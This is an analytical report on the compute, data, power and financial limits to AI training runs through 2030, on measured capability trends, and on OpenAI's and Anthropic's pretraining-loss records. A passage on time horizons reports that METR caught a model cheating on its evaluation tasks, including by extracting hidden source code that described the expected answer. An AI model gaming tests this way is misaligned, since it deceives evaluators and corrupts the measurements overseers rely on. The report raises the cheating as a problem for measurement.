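The 2024 analysis also assumed that a lab would use about 80% of its compute for training. This share follows if serving a model takes as much compute as training it did and the next model takes four times as much to train, because the lab serves the old model while it trains the new one. The share may be too high now, since Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for generated text seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. But if only 20% went to training, the median chip estimate would fall to about 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is still slightly above the run in question.

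### Data

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model with 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens. At 60 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a smaller model on 1,400 trillion tokens.

The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion, excluding duplicates. The figure could be as low as 100 trillion if it counts only collections already compiled, or as high as 3,000 trillion if it includes private data. Training once on 500 trillion tokens would allow a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

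The web should grow by about half by 2030, to 750 trillion tokens, which is nearly the 820 trillion needed, but much of that text is poor. Filtering for FineWeb, a public collection of web text, removed about 85% of the starting text. If a developer discards 80%, 150 trillion tokens remain, and the model has to go through them more than five times to reach 820 trillion.

Repeated text helps less than new text because the model has already learned part of what it can from each passage. The size of this difference matters a great deal here, but the Chinchilla formula doesn't cover repeated text. At the high end of its range, Epoch AI allowed ten passes and generously counted each as new data.

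Images and video could add about as much data as the web's text. Epoch AI counted roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet. At 22 tokens for each image or second, that comes to about 400 trillion tokens. Recorded speech and other audio would add perhaps 50 to 100 trillion. After allowing for quality and repetition, Epoch estimated a range of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The upper compute estimate is over 3,000 times the lower one, partly because nobody knows how efficiently a model can encode video. It is also unclear how much training on video would improve a model's reasoning or programming.

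Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, could extend the supply much further. The main argument for it is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A developer can have a model write many programs, run them all, and train the next model only on those that pass their tests. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but less clearly for essays or legal advice.

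Generating the data also takes compute, and Epoch AI estimated how much. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current one, and therefore about 3.2 times as many parameters. Earlier research suggested that step-by-step reasoning improves a model's output about as much as ten times more training compute would, but takes ten times as much compute per answer. Producing one token of training text with the old model then takes 10 × 2 = 20 FLOP per parameter. That equals about 6 FLOP per parameter of the new model, which is also how much compute it takes to train on that token. So a fully synthetic training set would roughly double the total compute.

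Doubling compute is feasible in a field where it grows fourfold each year, but Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative. If the checks on synthetic data are imperfect, errors get through and more compute may stop helping. Models that train too heavily on the output of other models can also get worse, a problem researchers call model collapse. For these reasons, the 2024 ranges exclude synthetic data.

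The growth of reasoning models has since strengthened the case. In reinforcement learning, models train on their own attempts, so developers can use more compute without a matching increase in human text. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI notes that training sets had recently grown 2.7-fold a year and expects human text to become scarce, but it considers the problem surmountable.

### Latency

Even with unlimited chips, a training run can't finish instantly. Chips can process all the text in a batch at once, but they can't start the next batch until they've updated the model's parameters. Within a batch, each layer of the network needs the previous layer's output.

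Epoch AI estimated that one matrix multiplication, the basic operation in these networks, takes at least 13.7 microseconds on a group of eight connected chips, two thirds of it for communication between the chips. Each layer needs four multiplications in sequence, and training goes through the layer twice, once to predict and once to work out the adjustments. The eight multiplications take a minimum of about 110 microseconds per layer.

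A model with about 850 layers would then need roughly a tenth of a second per batch, so it could process about 230 million batches in nine months. At 60 million tokens per batch, it could train on 14 quadrillion tokens, and the largest run would use about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Very large clusters also have to pass results between groups of chips, which takes longer. Taking this into account, Epoch AI put the limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

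This calculation uses a guess about GPT-4's batch size, and beyond some point larger batches waste compute because the extra text barely improves each update. But the low end of the range is 15 times larger than the run the analysis considered feasible, so latency is unlikely to limit training before 2030.

### Money

The cluster for the largest training run of 2030 would cost about $200 billion on current trends, close to 1% of US GDP, according to Epoch AI's 2025 report. Each model would cost less, in the billions, because a developer can use the same cluster for several years and for many other jobs.

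Somebody still has to pay for the cluster before it earns anything. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending, which is what it spends on buildings and equipment. When free cash flow turns negative, the company has to use its savings, borrow, or sell shares, and construction then depends on what lenders and investors believe about AI. An AI developer that rents its hardware avoids most of the capital spending, but its cloud provider takes on the same risk and recovers the money by charging the developer for compute.

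Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute has increased about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At its rate, Anthropic's annualised bill of nearly $40 billion would reach about $160 billion in the autumn of 2027 and $640 billion a year later. Revenue would have to keep up. Epoch AI's 2025 report found that the leading labs' revenues had tripled each year. If that continued, they would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, but a compute bill that quadrupled each year would still grow faster.

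Investors have been willing to cover the difference. Anthropic went public in November 2026, after setting out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Even so, $30 billion would pay for less than a sixth of a $200 billion cluster.

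In an article on the pace of construction, Epoch AI argues that nobody will pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because a mistake would be too expensive. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next.

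### Construction time

Larger expansions of compute take longer to deliver results because they depend on slower kinds of construction. Epoch AI estimated how long it would take, at different levels of investment by one lab, from the decision to invest until the compute is ready.

| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
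| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in a lab's stock of compute adds about a year to lead times. The delays accumulate because investors want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. In mid-2025, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and its stock was growing about 2.2 times a year. Simple extrapolation gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected it around 2035 because of the longer lead times.

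The size of this effect is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same article, Epoch AI puts the added delay at eight months per tenfold increase and considers four months plausible. Build times also vary widely between projects. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, whereas Meta's Hyperion, a data centre of more than 1.5 GW, will take four or five years. Spending in 2026 shows no sign of a slowdown yet, since OpenAI's has grown faster than the 2.2 times a year in the forecast. But most of that money went to hardware ordered a year or more earlier, so a slowdown in new commitments would appear late.

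A lab's training runs can grow faster than its stock of compute if each new run gets a larger share of that stock. In 2024, the final training runs of OpenAI's released models used about 10% of its research and development compute. If runs grow fivefold a year while the stock grows 2.2 times, that share reaches 100% in less than three years. Epoch AI expected labs to sustain fivefold growth this way for only another one or two years. Increasing the share also takes compute away from the experiments that produce better methods.

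The world's supply of AI hardware also limits how fast training runs can grow. A frontier run in 2025 used about 2.5% of all installed AI computing capacity while it ran, and Epoch AI's 2025 report projects that this capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year. If the compute used in a run grows fourfold a year, one run would need 40% of the world's capacity after five years. If runs also keep getting 20% longer each year, as they have since 2010, the share needed in 2030 falls to 16%. That is still about twice the average share that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each used for all their work in 2025. Fourfold annual growth until 2030 therefore requires either that the leading developer control a much larger share of the world's AI hardware than these labs did, or that hardware production accelerate.

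### Deliberate restraint

Developers may also choose to train more slowly. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry together control the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal and has begun working with outside evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

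In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the parameter values a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

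The delay applies only to Anthropic, which can end it at any time. It also has little effect on the long-term trend. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a six-week delay makes the largest run on any given date about 15% smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland favours limiting the compute that companies use for AI research, which would restrict experiments as well as the final training run.

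Anthropic is also trying a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve later models. Amodei would like a law that requires 60 to 90 days, and he wants the government to be able to block training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. Congress has not passed such a law. He opposes a general pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

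OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, support limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. As Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the labs would agree on the limits together and have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. The proposal imposes no obligations until other labs agree to it.

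Even an agreement to limit training might not reduce training compute by much. Pachocki has suggested defining the limit by pretraining loss, but a lab that reached that limit could spend its remaining compute on reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan objects to the idea partly for this reason.

The four layers of controls in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence do not limit the size of training runs. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train frontier models should monitor them during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and report to a committee of the board, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding,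 but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute as a threshold for safety obligations, as 机器之心 explains. Developers may exceed the threshold if they meet those obligations, so the laws don't cap training compute.

### What the limits allow

If the largest training run grows only as fast as the world's installed capacity, 2.3 times a year, it will rise from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to about 1.4 × 10²⁸ by the end of 2030. That is a 28-fold increase, while a run of 2 × 10²⁹ would be a 400-fold increase. Middle estimates of the physical limits allow the larger run, but it also requires funding, construction and one developer's share of the hardware to keep growing on schedule. The largest run is therefore more likely to fall between these two figures than to reach 2 × 10²⁹.

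| Constraint | What it allows by 2030 | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Moderate. Record sites have grown quickly since 2024, but the largest would need exceptional amounts of power. |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | Moderate. It depends on grid connections and on one company's share of the supply. |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | Moderate. Sales up to 2026 fit the projection, but the share available for one run is uncertain. |
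| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | Weak. The value of repeated text and video is unclear, and the range leaves out synthetic data. |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP | Weak in detail, but even the low end is 15 times larger than a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. |
| Money | A cluster of about $200 billion, if revenue and investment keep growing | Weak. Investors could change their minds within months. |
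| Construction time | Less than a trillion-dollar cluster, which would arrive around 2035 | Weak. The added delay per tenfold increase could be four months or a year. |
| Deliberate restraint | No ceiling on training compute under the commitments described here | Firm for December 2026, but a new law or agreement could change it. |

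## How fast have measured abilities improved?

The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen more than twice as fast since September 2024 as it did before. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the models that set a record among non-reasoning models on release, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That line rises by 6 points a year. A second line, fitted to the record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 14 points a year. It also starts 4.7 points above the first, which equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. GPT-4.5 scored highest in the first group, at 137.6, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had reached 142.7 ten weeks earlier.

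The second line, extended to November 2026, gives a top score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The line reaches 174 in April 2027, about five months after Fable 5.2 set the record.

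Part of that lead may come from a shift in the scale. GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder, has a score of 169 in the newsletter but had 166 in Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The index estimates all models and tests together, so new results can change old scores. If every score has risen by three points since Epoch AI fitted the line, that shift accounts for half of the six-point lead. A real speed-up would fit METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as before October 2025 (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

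A single score also hides differences between subjects. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

### Longer tasks

Growth in METR's time horizon has sped up too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year.

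Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The horizon has doubled five times in 21 months. At the original rate, it would still be under seven hours.

METR has had to keep adding harder tasks to measure this growth. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 had a measured human time, and the rest had estimates. In May, METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. The November figure comes from newer, harder tasks, so the 50 minutes and the 27 hours were measured on different tests.

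### Testing for acceleration

Comparing two straight lines can exaggerate a change of pace, because random variation can make any stretch of a record look fast or slow. Epoch AI's April 2026 study is a more careful test, which scored eight kinds of curve on how well they predicted later models' results. Its four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the time horizon counts as accelerating only if its doubling time gets shorter.

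The candidates ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Between these were separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line that could bend wherever that best fit the data, and four curves that steepened smoothly at different rates. Predicting later models' results is a fairer test than matching past ones, because a flexible curve can nearly always match past results better than a simple one. For the ECI, the first forecasts used only models released up to June 2024.

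Frequent releases can also make progress look faster, because developers reveal each small gain sooner. To check for this, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, one of which used a straight line to fill in the days between record-setting models. In all four, the broad conclusions were the same, and the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index.

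But several steepening curves did nearly as well on each of these three measures. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily data, the top-ranked fit could change. The data were therefore not enough to tell whether progress changed pace once and then continued at a steady rate, as two straight lines imply, or is still accelerating, as a steepening curve implies.

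Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted the scores best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI may also have missed a real change, because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

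Epoch AI doubts that the acceleration extends to all kinds of work. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, two skills that developers have deliberately tried to improve. Both are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Where answers are harder to check, progress may not have sped up.

### Work that is harder to check

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) to test AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture and video animation. Evaluators decide whether each result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2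 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

These results are strong evidence that improvement has spread beyond problems whose answers can be checked automatically. They can't show that improvement has accelerated, because the index has no results from before reasoning models. The percentages are also a poor measure of how much better the agents became, since many projects may have needed only a small improvement to pass.

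METR's newer tests of judgement give weaker results. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Models have still improved at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at this task, but it rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

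Tests on employers' own tasks also show a gap between benchmark results and real work. Hong gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores. OpenAI has found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and simpler to check.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates this gap by comparing the horizons at 80% success that Naam derives from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. The derived horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of progress.

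Some gap between METR's results and performance in everyday work is to be expected. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so it compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Someone familiar with the code might finish much sooner. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people assess the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

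A constant gap would delay practical usefulness without changing the rate of improvement. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, benchmark trends will overstate the speed of progress as well as its level. But four months is a short period for measuring a trend, and the horizons he derives from the ECI are estimates, not direct measurements by METR.

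### How precise is a time horizon?

METR calculates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. If a task takes people a time t, the model's chance of success is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Two models can share a horizon and still differ greatly in reliability. With a horizon of 12 hours and β = 1, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of three hours. With β = 0.6, it reaches 80% only on tasks of about 70 minutes.

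GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it had a 50% chance of completing tasks of that length. That 50% is an average, and the chance varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The method can also give a model a longer horizon for failing very easy tasks, which strong models occasionally do. These failures flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. In March, METR (2026) counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

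METR tried several other changes. The table shows how long progress would take to make up the difference from each, at one doubling every 3.6 months. The last two rows adjust Opus 4.6 by METR's typical corrections for recent or leading models.

| Change to the analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | |
| Count all attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours | 1.5 months |
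| Use only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes | 2.7 months |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours | Under 1 month |
| Correct for errors in human times | About 8 hours (5 to 12) | About 2 months (0 to 5) |

Leaving out public tasks has a large effect almost entirely because of a few optimisation problems that Opus 4.6 solved unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and its confidence intervals often run from half to twice the stated horizon.

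Measurements of how long tasks take humans are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its expert estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the longest times are probably overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

Errors of this size matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

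One bias could still affect the estimated doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, they would have finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easier ones would have. METR would then underestimate how fast the horizon grew as models moved on to harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. As models get better at finding flaws in a test, their scores become harder to interpret, even if the tasks stay the same.

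### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

METR's chart shows human time on a logarithmic scale, so growth from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's method also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It instead fitted a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that converts human time into difficulty for AI.

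The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. The step from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. To test the new curve, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each from the other four. Their estimates were more accurate than the standard ones on all 12 measures. Most of the gain in accuracy was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. The two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the correction does not remove the recent gains in ability.

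Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, their estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons after a simple rescaling. METR's chart may therefore track software ability well even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. *BRIDGE* (2026) likewise found that the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty across METR's tasks.

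The connection between how long a task takes humans and how often AI succeeds at it is weaker in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the two had little correlation in video understanding, and a later study that found a similar result across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. They also see no reason why the relationship should stay the same for tasks longer than those METR has used.

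Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree on a thermometer always means the same rise in temperature. A claim that AI is improving exponentially, or has hit a wall, needs such a scale.

Whether ability appears to grow linearly or exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. In the formula for Epoch AI's mathematics index, we can replace the model's ability θ with A = e^θ and the question's difficulty b with B = e^b. The chance of a correct answer becomes A^a/(A^a + B^a), where a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Every prediction stays the same, but linear growth in θ becomes exponential growth in A. This is why the Epoch Capabilities Index can rise in a straight line while the time horizon doubles every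 few months, and why neither shape proves that AI itself is improving linearly or exponentially.

Changing the scale does not affect which of two models scores higher. It may straighten a gentle curve on a chart, but it can't remove a sudden change of pace. The finding that progress sped up around September 2024 is therefore more secure than any estimate of how much it sped up, especially over several years. The change appears on three measures, although all three rely heavily on the same two subjects.

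Models have kept improving on the tasks measured, and on most of the long-running measures they have improved faster since late 2024. The trends don't show why. Epoch AI's latest ECI analysis classes only seven of the models released up to GPT-4.5 as reasoning models, but all of the later ones. Reasoning and non-reasoning models overlap for less than six months, so dividing models by whether they reason is almost the same as dividing them by date. Any other change that began around the same time, in training data, compute or engineering, could produce the same pair of trend lines.

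## Has pretraining stopped paying off?

Capability measures reflect everything a developer does to a model, so they can keep rising even if one stage of training has stopped helping. By late 2024, many people in the field suspected that pretraining had stopped helping. That November, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information, a technology news site, reported the same month that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In December, Sutskever told a research conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute was growing but the supply of web text was not.

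OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. It scored lower on the ECI than the reasoning model o1, from December 2024, which made reinforcement learning look like the better use of compute. Raschka was among those who disagreed, arguing during 2025 that pretraining was still improving but was too boring to get much attention.

Outsiders couldn't check either view, because the leading labs kept their pretraining losses secret. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record as part of his proposal for shared limits on development, and Kaplan published Anthropic's twelve days later.

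### OpenAI's record

OpenAI tested 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, on the same held-out sample of its own code. The table shows seven entries, the first two from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the rest from 机器之心.

| Model | Release | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
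| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Internal model | Unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 |

Perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the internal model. Both numbers are low because code is much more predictable than ordinary prose. OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The company expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

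GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any earlier model in the table, so pretraining had not stopped working, but the gain was modest. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by about 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If each step was a tenfold increase in compute, as OpenAI's naming convention implies, then under the corrected Chinchilla formula the second fall should have been about two thirds of the first, or 0.053. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are rounded and the formula was fitted to losses on other text. The GPT-4.5 team believed that even small improvements in loss can change a model's behaviour disproportionately, according to a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes software for AI developers.

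Pretraining's record looks worse after GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between the two came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models.

However, a flat stretch in this record is weak evidence that extra compute had stopped helping, because OpenAI often builds new models from old ones. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes most of them as modifications of one another, and o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o, 0.904. When a developer trains several reasoning models on similar base models, the loss stays flat even if a larger pretraining run would have lowered it. GPT-4.5 was the only clearly larger base model OpenAI released in this period, and its loss was lower.

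### How sharp was the break?

In METR's two-line fit, by Cotra and Denain, which excludes the internal model, OpenAI's loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. In other fits, the later decline is four to ten times as fast as the earlier one. At the main fit's later rate, the loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

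Scaling laws predict the opposite. If reducible loss follows C^(−0.178), where C is training compute, then

yearly fall in loss ≈ 0.178 × reducible loss × yearly growth in ln C

When compute grows by the same factor each year, the last term is constant, but the reducible loss keeps shrinking, so the loss should fall by less each year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, each year's fall would be about 24% smaller than the one before. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute would have to grow more than seven times as fast.

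More hardware alone could not explain GPT-6.2 Astra's loss, which is 0.115 lower than GPT-4.5's. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, that tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.034. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed about 2,400 times GPT-4.5's compute to reach Astra's loss. That is about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than twice the largest run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030. Either OpenAI's methods or data became much better, or GPT-4.5 improved unusually little for its compute, or the measurements are misleading.

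How sharp the break looks also depends on which models we count. If we leave out every model that did not beat an earlier one, most of the flat stretch disappears. The loss then falls by 0.114 in the 27 months from GPT-3.5 (dated to ChatGPT's launch in November 2022) to GPT-4.5, and by another 0.115 in the 21 months from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. On this count, the pace rose by only about 30%. If we start from GPT-4 instead, which came out less than four months after ChatGPT, the later pace is 3.7 times the earlier one.

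The data support some acceleration, but the factor of seven is fragile. Even if loss fell by the same amount in each period, that would be better than scaling laws predict for steadily growing compute.

### Anthropic's record

The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It was 0.279 for each of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025. In 2026 it was 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April, 0.243 for Opus 5.5 in September and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Three unreleased models from August, September and November reached 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. 机器之心 reports that, according to Kaplan, the November model is the strongest in use inside the company.

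These numbers don't show that Claude 1 predicted text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, because the two companies tested their models on different text, and some text is easier to predict. They may also divide the total surprise by different units. For example, a loss of 0.9 per token equals 0.3 per character if the average token has three characters. We can compare when the curves bend and how steep each one is afterwards relative to before, but not their heights or the size of a particular fall.

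机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. The published figures support this only if they include unreleased models.

| Period | Fall in loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (23 months) | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview (14 months) | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 (5 to 7 months) | 0.013 | 0.022 to 0.031 |
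| Mythos Preview to the November internal model (7 months) | 0.025 | 0.043 |

The rate to Fable 5.2 is a range because Anthropic released that model on 9 November, but 机器之心 dates it to September. The last row compares a model on its release date with one that Anthropic had not yet released. Developers usually finish a model some time before they release it, and all three unreleased models are at the end of the record, so including them makes recent progress look faster. Cotra and Denain avoided this problem in the OpenAI fit by leaving out its internal model. If we do the same for Anthropic, the loss fell by 0.022 to 0.031 a year in 2026, compared with 0.025 a year previously, so any acceleration was small.

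Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, according to an update to METR's analysis reported in the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests that the speedup is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Anthropic's earlier progress also counts against a general plateau in 2024 and 2025, since at least one leading lab's base models were still improving.

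### Why did OpenAI's loss fall so quickly?

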